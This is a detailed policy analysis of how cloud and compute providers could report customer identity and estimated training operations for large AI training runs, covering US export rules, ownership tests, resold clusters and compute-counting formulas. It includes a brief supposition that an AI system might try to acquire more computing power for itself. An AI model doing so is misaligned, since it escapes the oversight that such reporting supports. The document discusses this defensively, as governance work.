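For years, US law did not treat renting out computing power as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security took that position in a January 2009 advisory opinion and repeated it in 2014, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* recounts.

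The November 2026 rule narrows that position by requiring a licence for chips bound for data centers that serve companies tied to China, Macau or other listed countries. The requirement applies only if the sender has "knowledge" of that use, and it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops.

The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is low compared with what frontier training needs. Chips in the H200's class each have a TPP below 21,000, so a site needs more than 570 of them to reach the threshold, while a frontier cluster in 2024 had thousands to tens of thousands. The rule can therefore cover sites that could not train a leading model in any reasonable time.

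An operator that spreads customers over several buildings may still reach the threshold. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the count also extends across "linked data centers", which share resources, balance work and copy data among themselves as one system. The firm advises companies with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve the affected customers from the rest.

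The ultimate-parent test applies to the company at the top of a customer's corporate structure, so a firm registered and run in Singapore falls within the rule if its ultimate parent is in Beijing. The beneficial-owner test in the 2024 draft instead covered individuals who controlled the customer or held at least a quarter of it. If a Chinese citizen owned 30 per cent of a Singaporean firm with no parent company, the draft would have required the provider to name that person, but the stake alone would not bring the firm under the November rule.

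The accompanying duty to investigate is wider than the licence test. Data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must carry out what the Bureau of Industry and Security calls "robust due diligence" on their customers. They must find out whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls all or part of a customer, directly or through others. A data center may have to learn about the 30 per cent stake even if it does not need a licence. This produces the sort of ownership file that Egan and Heim wanted, though companies collect it to decide whether they need a licence.

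The duty also continues after the chips arrive. If a data center later begins to serve affected customers above the threshold, its owner, its operator or whoever makes the transfer must get a licence. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies even to a holder of the chips who took no part in the original sale. Data centers that already provided such services when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

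A licence application can identify a data center's customers before they start work, earlier than most reports would. However, it does not record those customers' training runs, even if they could use the chips for training.

The rule's reporting condition concerns chip shipments. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Shipments to recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter, re-exporter or transferor files the required reports. Those reports could show officials where American cloud companies are installing chips abroad, which would help them check locations given in future training reports.

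The Bureau is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests that industry consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites.

### Where the texts agree and differ

Almost all of these texts cover who is using the computing power, except the cluster report under Executive Order 14110, which was about the machines. Governments and researchers evidently regard the customer's identity as the basic field, but they disagree about how far up the chain of ownership the provider should look and whether it should tell the government or just keep a record.

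The 10<sup>26</sup> threshold counts the work in one training run, while the cluster threshold and the 12,000,000 TPP threshold measure how fast machines can work. A provider could therefore cross either of the latter two without hosting a large training run. The cluster threshold corresponds to roughly 100,000 chips and the TPP threshold to several hundred.

Only the January 2024 draft would have required providers to report a customer's name, an estimate of operations and dates in one filing. It covered only foreign customers, so it would not have given the government an independent check on most leading American developers. The September 2024 proposal covered those developers but relied on what they reported about themselves. Requiring providers to report the same three items for domestic customers would have provided that independent check.

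The rules and proposals differ more on purpose and security. Egan and Heim's proposal and SB 1047 would both have had the provider collect a statement of purpose, but neither made it a routine entry in a report to government. The 2024 draft omitted purpose and included security. The export rules focus on keeping prohibited users away from the chips, and the January 2026 rule adds a promise about where the weights go. None of these rules or proposals requires the provider to report how a developer tested its model for dangerous abilities. Executive Order 14110 had asked for that information from the developer, which had run the tests.

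## Customer identity when compute is resold or spread over several providers

A training run can involve several parties that a provider might reasonably call "the customer". For example, a French AI company might train a model on rented machines in Virginia, with its Irish subsidiary signing the contract, an investor in Abu Dhabi paying the bills, and the company's founder holding 40 per cent of its shares. Even if none of them is hiding anything, the provider could report any of the four as the customer.

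The Irish subsidiary is the account holder, the investor is the payer, the founder is the beneficial owner and the French company is the developer. A government that wants to know who will control the finished model mostly needs the developer's name, but the provider's best evidence is about the account holder.

The January 2024 draft left this gap open. The text that AGORA reproduces defines the customer as whoever contracts with the provider for an account, and a beneficial owner as an individual. The French company is neither, so a provider could probably have filled in every entry without naming it.

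### What a provider can check

| Meaning of "customer" | Evidence | Grade | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account holder | Contract, company register, tax number | Checked | Whether the company does any of the work itself |
| Payer | Bank, card or wallet records | Payment observed; payer's name checked if a bank has verified it | Why this party is paying |
| Beneficial owner | Share register, identity documents | Checked where records are available, otherwise relayed | Owners who hold shares through other people or companies |
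| Developer | Contract terms, access addresses, contact with engineers | Relayed, or checked if independent evidence confirms it | Whether another organisation directs the work |

The account holder's identity should be fairly easy to verify. Egan and Heim point out that companies already have the necessary documents for their banks. An order large enough for frontier training usually goes through a sales team, and a provider may already run similar checks to make sure it gets paid. Heim and colleagues rated identity verification "likely feasible" if the process is rigorous and focuses on large users.

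The 2024 draft would have required a provider to verify a foreign customer's identity before opening the account, using documents, other methods or both, and to record how it resolved any substantial discrepancy. A register entry proves that a company exists, but not that the person signing the contract is authorized to act for it. The draft would have required further information about signatories only when the ordinary checks failed or raised doubts. For orders of this size, a provider could reasonably check the signatory every time.

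Egan and Heim argue that tying every account to a real legal entity would make it harder for an AI system to obtain more computing power for itself, if it tried to.

Payments are easy to observe, but they vary in how well they identify the customer. A bank transfer is better evidence of identity than a card number typed into a form, because the sending bank has normally identified its client. A cryptocurrency wallet address shows where the money came from but not who controls the wallet. If a provider invests in a customer by supplying credits for its own machines, as in one of the draft's examples, it has no outside payment to trace.

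A provider's logs also show the internet addresses from which people administer the account. Regular log-ins from the French company's own network would support the claim that it is the developer. Log-ins from a contractor's office would not disprove that claim, because an address identifies a network connection and not the user's employer.

### Owners, parents and headquarters

The draft defines a beneficial owner as someone with a 25 per cent stake or "substantial control", which matches a FinCEN rule that Egan and Heim quote. If five shareholders each own 20 per cent of a company, none of them meets the ownership threshold, so the provider has to decide who exercises substantial control, which takes more judgement than checking the size of a stake.

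Indirect holdings make ownership harder to calculate. Suppose a woman owns 60 per cent of a holding company, which owns 40 per cent of the customer. Multiplying these gives her 24 per cent, just under the threshold. But her majority normally lets her decide how the holding company uses its 40 per cent stake, which would put her well over it. The draft's wording, "owns or controls", favours the higher figure, but it did not explain how to do the calculation, so two careful providers could give different answers about the same customer.

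The evidence is also uneven, because some countries publish the names of shareholders and others do not. Egan and Heim hoped that the US ownership register, due to open in January 2024, would make it harder to hide behind shell companies, though they expected determined buyers to keep hiding their identities. FinCEN's interim rule of March 2025 exempted companies formed in the United States, so the register is little help with an American shell company. Egan and Heim also suggested that a government team could carry out its own investigations and spot checks, because so few organisations buy computing power on this scale.

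Export rules focus on companies instead of individuals. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 chip rule and its November 2026 remote-access rule both depend on where a customer's ultimate parent is headquartered. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* had applied the same idea to training in January 2025. It listed as a warning sign any request to help train certain advanced models for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent outside a group of approved countries. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule's rescission in November 2026 removed the category of model weights on which the warning depended.

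A customer's legal name is much easier to establish than its headquarters. The company register in the country where the customer is incorporated records one official name, but the location of the headquarters depends on how the business operates. A company can have its registered office at a law firm in the Cayman Islands, most of its engineers in Singapore and its chief executive in Beijing. The provider can look at annual reports, tax residence and where senior managers work, but these may point to different places, and the company may move.

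To find a customer's ultimate parent, the provider has to trace ownership upward, one owner at a time. Each step may lead to another country, and one closed ownership register can stop the search. The search may also end at a trust, or at a group of shareholders none of whom holds a majority. For a listed company, audited group accounts can usually identify the parent, and the provider can report it as checked. For a private group, the provider may have only a chart drawn by the customer, and would then report the parent as relayed from the customer.

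The two tests can miss different owners. If the French company had no large shareholder and had signed the contract through an American subsidiary with American managers, a provider looking for individuals with 25 per cent stakes might find no foreign owner. It might then treat the account as exempt, because the draft exempted accounts opened for use by a wholly American customer. The ultimate-parent test would identify the French company but, like the November rule, would miss an individual with a large minority stake.

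For a routine report, the parent's name is the more useful of the two because it groups all of one developer's subsidiaries. It also reveals less about private individuals, whose documents can stay in the provider's files.

### A cluster leased twice

Suppose a chip-rental firm owns 20,000 accelerators and leases them all to a cloud company for two years. The cloud company assigns 16,000 of them to a developer, which trains a model on them for three months.

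If the rental firm runs the machines, it has the power readings and hardware logs. But, as in any resale, only the cloud company deals with the developer, so the cloud company has much better evidence of who the developer is.

The cloud company should file the report. If the law put the duty only on the rental firm that owns the machines, the report would name the cloud company as the customer, and the government would still not know who was training the model. The rental firm can help by confirming the number of accelerators and where they are, especially if the cloud company has no staff on site.

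If both companies filed ordinary reports, an official could count 20,000 accelerators as 36,000, or one training run as two. This could happen under the 2024 draft because any American company offering computing services was a provider, and each provider had to report a qualifying deal that it knew about. An American reseller could adopt its supplier's customer-identification programme by agreement, but the draft had no similar arrangement for sharing a training report.

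The draft required foreign resellers to report through their American provider, which avoided duplicate reports and gave the department an American company to hold responsible. However, that company would have been certifying an identity that someone else had checked. Unless it examined the documents again, it would only have been passing on the other party's finding.

To make up for this, the draft required the American provider to ensure that each foreign reseller ran an identification programme, and to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed identified problems. The draft did not separately address a reseller that rents from another reseller, where the American provider has no contract with the company closest to the developer.

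According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the November 2026 remote-access rule covers computing power that a data center provides "to or for" companies tied to the listed countries. The word "for" suggests that the rule can apply when a Chinese developer buys through a Singaporean cloud company. The licence requirement still depends on what the supplier knows, so a supplier that knows only the cloud company's name may not realise that it needs a licence.

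A government could prevent double counting by having the company with the developer's contract file the full report and get a report number. Companies further up the chain would cite that number when they confirmed the hardware, and officials would leave those companies' figures out of the total. The number would also let a rental firm that hadn't been told the developer's name confirm its part without learning it.

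### Nvidia asks for the customer list

Chip suppliers have recently begun to ask their buyers who the end customers are. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* describes how closely Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, watches how chips are distributed among cloud companies. The same outlet reported in November 2026 that Nvidia now requires neoclouds to list their customers and each customer's capacity needs before it allocates any chips. This account comes from Faisal (2026), *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. Faisal adds that Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirement.

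Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* also refers to a claim that Nvidia told cloud providers to lease its chips only to customers Nvidia had approved. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report that sellers of Nvidia chips will not supply a neocloud that rents any capacity to Chinese firms.

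Nvidia's own limit on Chinese business was reportedly looser, though accounts differ. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a rule that cloud providers must earn 51 per cent of their revenue outside China. Faisal describes Nvidia refusing to sell to companies that rent more than half of their GPU capacity to Chinese firms. A neocloud that charges Chinese customers more than its other customers could pass the capacity test but fail the revenue test.

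If the reports are right, neoclouds can name their customers before the chips arrive, which weakens any argument that a customer field would be impractical. But unlike a report to government, a list for Nvidia is a forecast, and a neocloud competing for scarce chips has a reason to overstate demand. If the neocloud leases to a cloud company, the list may also include that company but not the developer.

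A neocloud that could lose its supply over one Chinese customer also has a strong incentive to describe one of doubtful nationality as Singaporean. A government receiving that description in a training report would want to know which register or group accounts the neocloud had checked.

### One developer, several providers

Large developers often get computing power from more than one source. Meta, for example, runs its own data centers and rents from neoclouds. In September 2025 CoreWeave disclosed that Meta had committed to pay it up to about $14.2 billion through 2031, and two months later Nebius disclosed a five-year agreement with Meta worth about $3 billion. Each provider knows what Meta rents from it, but neither has the other's records or Meta's own.

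A customer that splits a training run across several providers can cross a reporting threshold without any one provider noticing. If three providers each perform 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations of the same run, the total is 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. That exceeds the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in several US texts, although each provider's share is well below it. A developer might also split a run deliberately to avoid reporting, which is partly why Heim and colleagues want reporting standardised and combined across providers.

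Combining reports from several providers requires a way to tell when they describe the same customer. Names are unreliable for this, because one provider may have a contract with the parent company and another with a subsidiary. The 2024 draft included a "customer identifier" and a "transaction identifier", but it listed them among the payment details, so they would probably have differed between providers.

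A government could require every report to include the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that banks and regulators already use to tell companies apart, instead of inventing its own code. Accredited organisations issue the identifier under the supervision of the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation. For many companies, the public record also lists the direct and ultimate parent. This would reduce the provider's work on ownership, but the provider would still have to do some of it, because the parent entry follows accounting rules and can be blank.

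A company code shows that two reports concern the same developer, but that developer may be training several models at once, so officials also need an identifier for each training run.

The developer could create the run number itself. This would be easy, but the developer could give different numbers to different providers, by mistake or on purpose. The first provider could issue the number instead, but then the developer would have to give one provider's reference number to that provider's competitor.

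A government agency is a better issuer of run numbers. Heim and colleagues suggest that, before giving a developer access to its machines, a provider could ask for proof that the developer has notified the government of a large run. A run number could serve as that proof. The developer would get the number by notifying the agency, then give it to every provider it used. Each provider that received the number would file a report, even if its own share of the run was too small to trigger one. The agency could also compare the developer's list of providers with the reports filed, and ask about any that were missing.

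The provider could check with the agency that the number was genuine and belonged to this customer. It usually could not confirm that its machines had worked on that run rather than on another of the developer's projects, so it would relay that part of the entry without having checked it.

In the United States, the new Commerce Department unit for AI policy that Egan and Heim proposed would be well suited to issue the number. The scheme would also need a rule requiring developers to notify the unit, such as the one proposed in September 2024 but not finalized. In the European Union, the Commission already receives notices from developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and could reply with a number. Those notices may arrive after training has begun, so providers would sometimes have to add the number to an earlier report.

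Without an agency, providers could compare records directly. Egan and Heim support this but warn that US competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other. They are somewhat encouraged by an official statement that sharing information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and they recommend similar guidance for computing power. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the entries that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. The method works best if both lists use the same codes, so the Legal Entity Identifier would help here too.

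Similarly, the 2024 draft would have given providers a better chance of an exemption from the customer-identification rules if they joined an industry consortium for privacy-preserving data sharing. But the consortium's purpose was to detect malicious cyber activity, and the draft did not require it to total the compute used by training runs spread over several providers.

Sending reports to one agency would be simpler than having providers compare lists. No provider would need to see a rival's customers, and the agency would already have the developer's notice. But this would put commercially valuable information about every large developer in one place, and the agency would have to protect it.

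### When the provider is the developer

If Meta trains part of a model on its own cluster and part on CoreWeave's, each company should file a provider report for its own machines, using the same run number. Meta's separate notice as the developer would cover the whole run. Officials should compare that notice with the sum of the provider reports rather than add it to them.

When Meta trains a model on its own cluster, it is both the account holder and the developer, so it knows who the customer is. The report still needs an entry stating whether the provider and the developer belong to the same corporate group, to keep an official from treating Meta's two filings as independent sources. The entry would matter just as much for Google, where one part of the group can supply the machines and another can train the model. It could also record any large stake the provider holds in an outside developer.

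A legal duty that covers developers' use of their own machines may need a separate basis. Egan and Heim thought a new executive order would probably be necessary, because the existing order on customer identification covered only companies that sell computing services. The 2024 draft had the same limit. A law that applied only to companies with outside customers would cover the machines Meta rents but not the ones it owns, so officials could not work out the size of a run that used both.

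An outside check on a developer's own cluster has to come from other companies. Chip sellers have invoices, and a landlord or electricity supplier may have records of the site. Officials could use these records to find a cluster the developer had failed to declare, but they would have much more trouble finding an undeclared run on a cluster they already knew about.

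## Estimated operations

To convert billed chip-hours into operations, a provider has to estimate how heavily the customer used the chips and know or assume which number format the customer used. The developer can instead estimate the total from the size of the model and the amount of training data.

### Two formulas for the same total

The European Commission (2025) sets out both methods in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models. It wrote them for developers, but a compute provider can use the one that starts from the hardware:

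C = N × L × H × U

C is the total number of operations and N is the number of accelerators. L is the time they are in use, in seconds. H is the peak speed of one accelerator, in operations per second, and U is utilisation, the average share of that peak that the job achieves. If the number of accelerators changes during the run, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds the results. If the cluster mixes several types of chip, H is the average peak speed, weighted by the number of chips of each type.

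Utilisation, the share of a chip's maximum arithmetic that it actually performs, is always well below 100 per cent in large training runs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, gives a usual range of 20 to 60 per cent for language models. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory, and some calculations cannot start until others finish. Monitoring software often uses "utilisation" for the share of time a chip was busy. That figure is wrong for the formula, because a chip can be busy all day and still do only 40 per cent of the arithmetic it is capable of.

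The developer's formula starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training takes about 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of training tokens, which are the words or fragments of words that the model processes. In the forward pass, when the model produces its output, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

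This shortcut suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, so P should include only the active ones. If a model has a trillion parameters and uses 50 billion for each token, counting all of them would make the estimate 20 times too high.

| Input | Who knows it | Grade in a provider's report |
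|---|---|---|
| Accelerators (N) | Provider | Observed |
| Time (L) | Provider, for the hours it allocated; developer, for the hours it spent training | Observed for allocated hours |
| Peak speed (H) | Chip maker publishes it for each number format; developer chooses the format | Observed for the type of chip, usually relayed for the format |
| Utilisation (U) | Developer measures it; provider can sometimes infer it | Estimated |
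| Parameters and tokens (P and D) | Developer | Relayed |

Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware formula for regulation. It is simple, works for any training technique, and lets developers keep their model designs private. Unlike the other formula, it can be used by a provider without asking the customer for P and D.

### 20,000 accelerators for 90 days

Suppose a customer rents 20,000 accelerators for 90 days, and each has a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. This is close to the speed of Nvidia's H100, which the Commission puts at 989 trillion operations per second. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the chips could perform at most:

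20,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations

This figure is a ceiling because it assumes 100 per cent utilisation. The usual range is 30 to 45 per cent, which gives a total of 4.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 7.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The customer would need 64 per cent utilisation to reach a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days. At 40 per cent, it would take about 145 days.

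Two honest providers with identical records could put the same job on opposite sides of the threshold if one reported the maximum possible number of operations and the other reported a likely total. An official could reconcile the figures only if both providers had stated their assumptions.

Stating the inputs also exposes mistakes. Heim and colleagues write that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34 per cent utilisation, to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. With the Commission's figure for the H100's peak speed, those inputs give about 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and about 38,000 chips would be enough to reach 10<sup>26</sup>. Readers can catch the difference because Heim and colleagues published all their inputs.

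### How the number format changes the peak

Storing each number in fewer bits makes a computer's calculations faster but less precise. Erben and colleagues note that halving the bits typically doubles a chip's peak speed. They describe 16-bit arithmetic as the publicly known industry standard in 2025 and 8-bit arithmetic as promising. The customer in the example could have used either.

| Format | Peak speed per chip | Ceiling for 90 days | At 30 to 45 per cent utilisation |
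|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 10<sup>15</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 4.7 to 7.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 8-bit | 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 9.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the number format. A developer could therefore cross a threshold by changing the format, without renting more chips or renting them for longer. The rule makes sense because, according to Erben and colleagues, models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well in either format. Giving 8-bit operations half the weight would understate what a model trained in that format could do.

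However, the estimate in the 8-bit row may be too high. A faster format does not remove every delay, so utilisation may fall when the peak doubles. Developers also mix formats within a run, using more precise ones for sensitive steps. When the mix is unclear, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the smallest format and accepting that the result may be an overestimate.

Some Nvidia chips can skip half the numbers in a calculation if the developer has set them to zero in a regular pattern. Data sheets often advertise the doubled speed that results, but most training does not use this feature. A provider that copied the larger figure would double its estimate, so a report should state that the peak speed it uses is for ordinary "dense" arithmetic.

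### A check against Llama 3.1 405B

Few developers publish enough information to check the two formulas against each other. Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters released in 2024. The training run was small by late-2026 standards, but the same arithmetic applies to runs of any size.

Erben and colleagues report that Meta used 16,384 H100s. They calculate 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations with the formula 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. This implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. A more detailed count that includes the extra work of processing long texts gives 4.06 × 10<sup>25</sup>, about 7 per cent more.

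Meta's model card lists 30.84 million H100-hours, equal to about 78 days on the whole cluster, and its technical paper reports a utilisation of 38 to 43 per cent in 16-bit arithmetic. From these figures, the hardware formula gives 4.2 to 4.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. This is 3 to 16 per cent above the detailed count, perhaps because some of the hours were used for work outside the main run.

The ceiling for the same chip-hours is 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A provider that reported only the ceiling would have put Llama 3.1 405B above a 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, although training the model took less than half that many operations.

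The agreement is good partly because Meta had measured its own utilisation, whereas a provider may have to assume it, which can lead to large errors. One of the Commission's examples is a language model with a billion parameters and 370,000 H100-hours. The Commission assumes 50 per cent utilisation and estimates 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. By the developer's formula, a model that size would need about 110 trillion tokens to use that many operations, but the most data-heavy models in the Commission's other examples used 36 trillion. Either the chips ran far below 50 per cent utilisation, or many of the hours went on something other than training this model.

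Erben and colleagues cite earlier work which found that, across a larger group of models, the two formulas usually agree and differ by at most a factor of two. They propose that regulators treat a more than tenfold gap as evidence that a developer broke the rules. This test is very loose, because a developer could report a third of its true total and still pass, and a twofold error is enough to decide which side of a threshold a run falls on.

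They also suggest combining the two results with a harmonic mean, an average that gives more weight to the smaller figure. If the hardware formula gives 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> and the developer's formula gives 7 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the harmonic mean is 9.3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, below the threshold, while an ordinary average is above it. Officials would learn more from seeing both figures, especially if a provider supplied one and the developer the other.

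### Capacity and work done

The November 2026 remote-access rule sets its threshold at 12,000,000 TPP, a unit of capacity. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the number format. The H100's TPP in 16-bit arithmetic is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The H200 has the same TPP because, as the think tank IFP explains, it contains the same processor with more and faster memory.

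A site therefore reaches the threshold with about 760 H100s or H200s (the earlier figure of 570 was a minimum for chips of this class). In 90 days, 760 H100s could perform at most 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 16-bit arithmetic, or 1.8 to 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> at 30 to 45 per cent utilisation. At 40 per cent, they would take more than ten years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

TPP alone does not show how many operations a site can perform. When a chip switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, its operations per second double but the number of bits halves, so its TPP stays the same. An official therefore needs to know the number format to calculate peak speed, which is TPP divided by the number of bits.

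The 20,000 accelerators in the earlier example have a combined TPP of about 320 million, nearly 27 times the threshold in the November rule, but they would probably perform fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days of 16-bit training. If the same customer kept them for a year at 40 per cent utilisation, they would perform about 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with no change in their TPP.

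A threshold set in operations can also be expressed as a number of chips running for a fixed time at a fixed utilisation. The last column below assumes 16-bit arithmetic.

| Threshold | Where it applies | H100s needed for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>23</sup> | EU test for whether a model may be "general-purpose" | About 33 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | EU presumption that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk | About 3,300 |
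| 10<sup>26</sup> | Laws in California, New York and Illinois, and a draft federal bill | About 32,500 |

The Commission first proposed 10<sup>22</sup> for the lowest threshold and raised it after a consultation, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. A small company can afford thirty-three chips, so this threshold would be far too low for a provider report about frontier training.

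The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* argues that the highest threshold, 10<sup>26</sup>, also lacks a strong technical basis. No model on the market had reached it when the Biden administration chose it in 2023. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Erben and colleagues, by contrast, want the EU to raise its 10<sup>25</sup> threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> because the lower one covers too many older models.

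A report that gives the estimated number of operations will still be useful after governments revise their compute thresholds, unlike one that only confirms that a run was "above the threshold".

### What belongs to one run

Developers train a model in stages, starting with pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large and general data set. They then adjust the model with smaller sets of examples (fine-tuning) and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good attempts. They may also use a model to write some of the training material (synthetic data). Along the way they test ideas on smaller models, and some of these experiments fail.

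For its systemic-risk threshold, the European Commission asks developers to count all computation that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. Some of its detailed rules differ from those Erben and colleagues proposed to it.

| Work | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count | Count |
| Generating private synthetic data | Count, including discarded samples | Leave out |
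| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | Leave out | Leave out |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | Leave out | Leave out |
| Testing the model | Leave out | Leave out |
| Training a separate model that scores answers | Leave out | Usually leave out |
| Training earlier models whose weights go into this one | Count | Depends on the method; sometimes only the largest |

The total can change a good deal depending on whether it includes synthetic data generation. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100, since the developer needed all of them to pick the best. Erben and colleagues would exclude all of it, because a developer can reuse such data for other models or buy it from another company, and they do not want the rules to treat data made in-house differently from data bought elsewhere. But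 they acknowledge that the AI Act's introductory text lists synthetic data generation among the activities to include, which makes the Commission's reading hard to avoid.

Combining models can produce an even larger gap. If a developer merges ten models, each trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations, into one mixture of experts, the Commission's rule gives 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest model, which gives 10<sup>25</sup>, though they recognise that a developer could exploit this to hide operations.

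To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. The Commission excludes this repeated work, but a provider that measures operations on the chips themselves will count it. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations to the usual six for each parameter and token, so the provider's count could be a third higher than the developer's even if both are correct.

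Little public evidence shows how developers divide their computing power among these stages. The best-known figure is for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025. DeepSeek spent about 20 per cent of the model's training computation on the stages after pre-training. Erben and colleagues expected that share to grow in the industry, and they found that DeepSeek was the only maker of reasoning models willing to describe its training in detail. The figure is too old to use as a standard allowance for models trained in 2026.

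Training outside pre-training can push a model over a threshold even when it accounts for only 20 per cent of the total operations. If pre-training takes 8.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and makes up the other 80 per cent, the whole run takes about 1.06 × 10<sup>26</sup>. A provider that hosted only the pre-training would report a figure below 10<sup>26</sup>, although the model's total was above it.

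Reinforcement learning also makes utilisation harder to estimate. For much of this stage, the model generates attempts one token at a time, and the chips usually spend far more time waiting for data from memory than they do in pre-training. A provider that applied a pre-training utilisation of 40 per cent to the whole rental could considerably overstate the number of operations in the later stages.

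Some training stages matter more than their operation counts suggest. Erben and colleagues calculate that one method of adjusting a 405-billion-parameter model to people's preferences takes about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, compared with 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> for the original training. They warn that such methods can still greatly improve particular abilities. A provider could not notice so small a job in its billing records, and the job would fall below any plausible compute threshold.

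A provider's total will therefore be higher than the developer's legal count if the customer used some of the chips for failed experiments and tests, and lower if the customer generated data or did part of the training elsewhere. For example, a company could download the weights of Llama 3.1 405B and train them further on rented chips. The provider would see the new training but none of the original 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the EU's duties for general-purpose models apply to a company that modifies someone else's model only if it uses more than a third of the original computation. For this model, that is about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

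The provider should not have to apply the counting rules, because it usually cannot tell the stages of a customer's work apart. It can instead report all the operations a customer's accelerators performed between two dates. The developer can then say how many of those operations belonged to the model and add any it performed elsewhere. This also works for a developer that updates one model continuously and has no distinct "run" to report.

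### The number a provider can attest to

For the example customer, the provider can attest to 43.2 million chip-hours (20,000 accelerators for 90 days), a figure taken directly from its records. If the report is due before the work begins, the provider can give the contracted hours and later replace them with the hours it delivered.

Calculating the ceiling requires only the chip-hours and the chip's published peak speed. That speed must be for the fastest format the chip supports, even if the customer reports using a slower one, or the result may not be a ceiling. For the example customer, whose chips support 8-bit arithmetic, the ceiling is 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

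A ceiling would be a poor trigger for a legal duty. About 6,500 H100s running for 90 days have an 8-bit ceiling of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but they would perform only 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent utilisation. A government that used the ceiling would receive many reports on runs a fifth of the size it meant to cover.

A range is more informative, as long as the provider justifies the utilisation it assumed. Performance counters and memory measurements can support that figure if the provider collects them. Power readings are easier to collect, but Heim and colleagues note that power does not rise in proportion to the number of operations, so the provider would first have to calibrate the readings for each type of chip. A provider without any of these could run a standard training job on its cluster and use the result as a reference.

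The Commission's margin of error is a rough guide to how narrow the range needs to be. The Commission accepts any method if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure reported. A provider meets that standard if it knows whether the customer used 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic and can support a utilisation of 30 to 45 per cent, because the middle of its range is then 5.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and the ends are 20 per cent away. If it has to use the full 20 to 60 per cent, the ends are 50 per cent from the middle. They are also 50 per cent from the middle if it can support the narrower utilisation range but does not know which arithmetic the customer used.

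The provider could narrow the range by asking the customer which format it used, but a customer that wanted to avoid a report would answer "16-bit". The provider should therefore file if the top of the range, calculated for the faster format, passes the threshold. In the example the top is 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup>, so the provider would send the government a report that included the customer's answer and a second, lower range based on it.

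| Entry | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 43.2 million | Observed: billing records |
| Ceiling | 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Calculated: chip-hours and published 8-bit peak |
| Range if 8-bit | 9.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Estimated: 30 to 45 per cent utilisation |
| Number format | 16-bit | Relayed: customer's statement |
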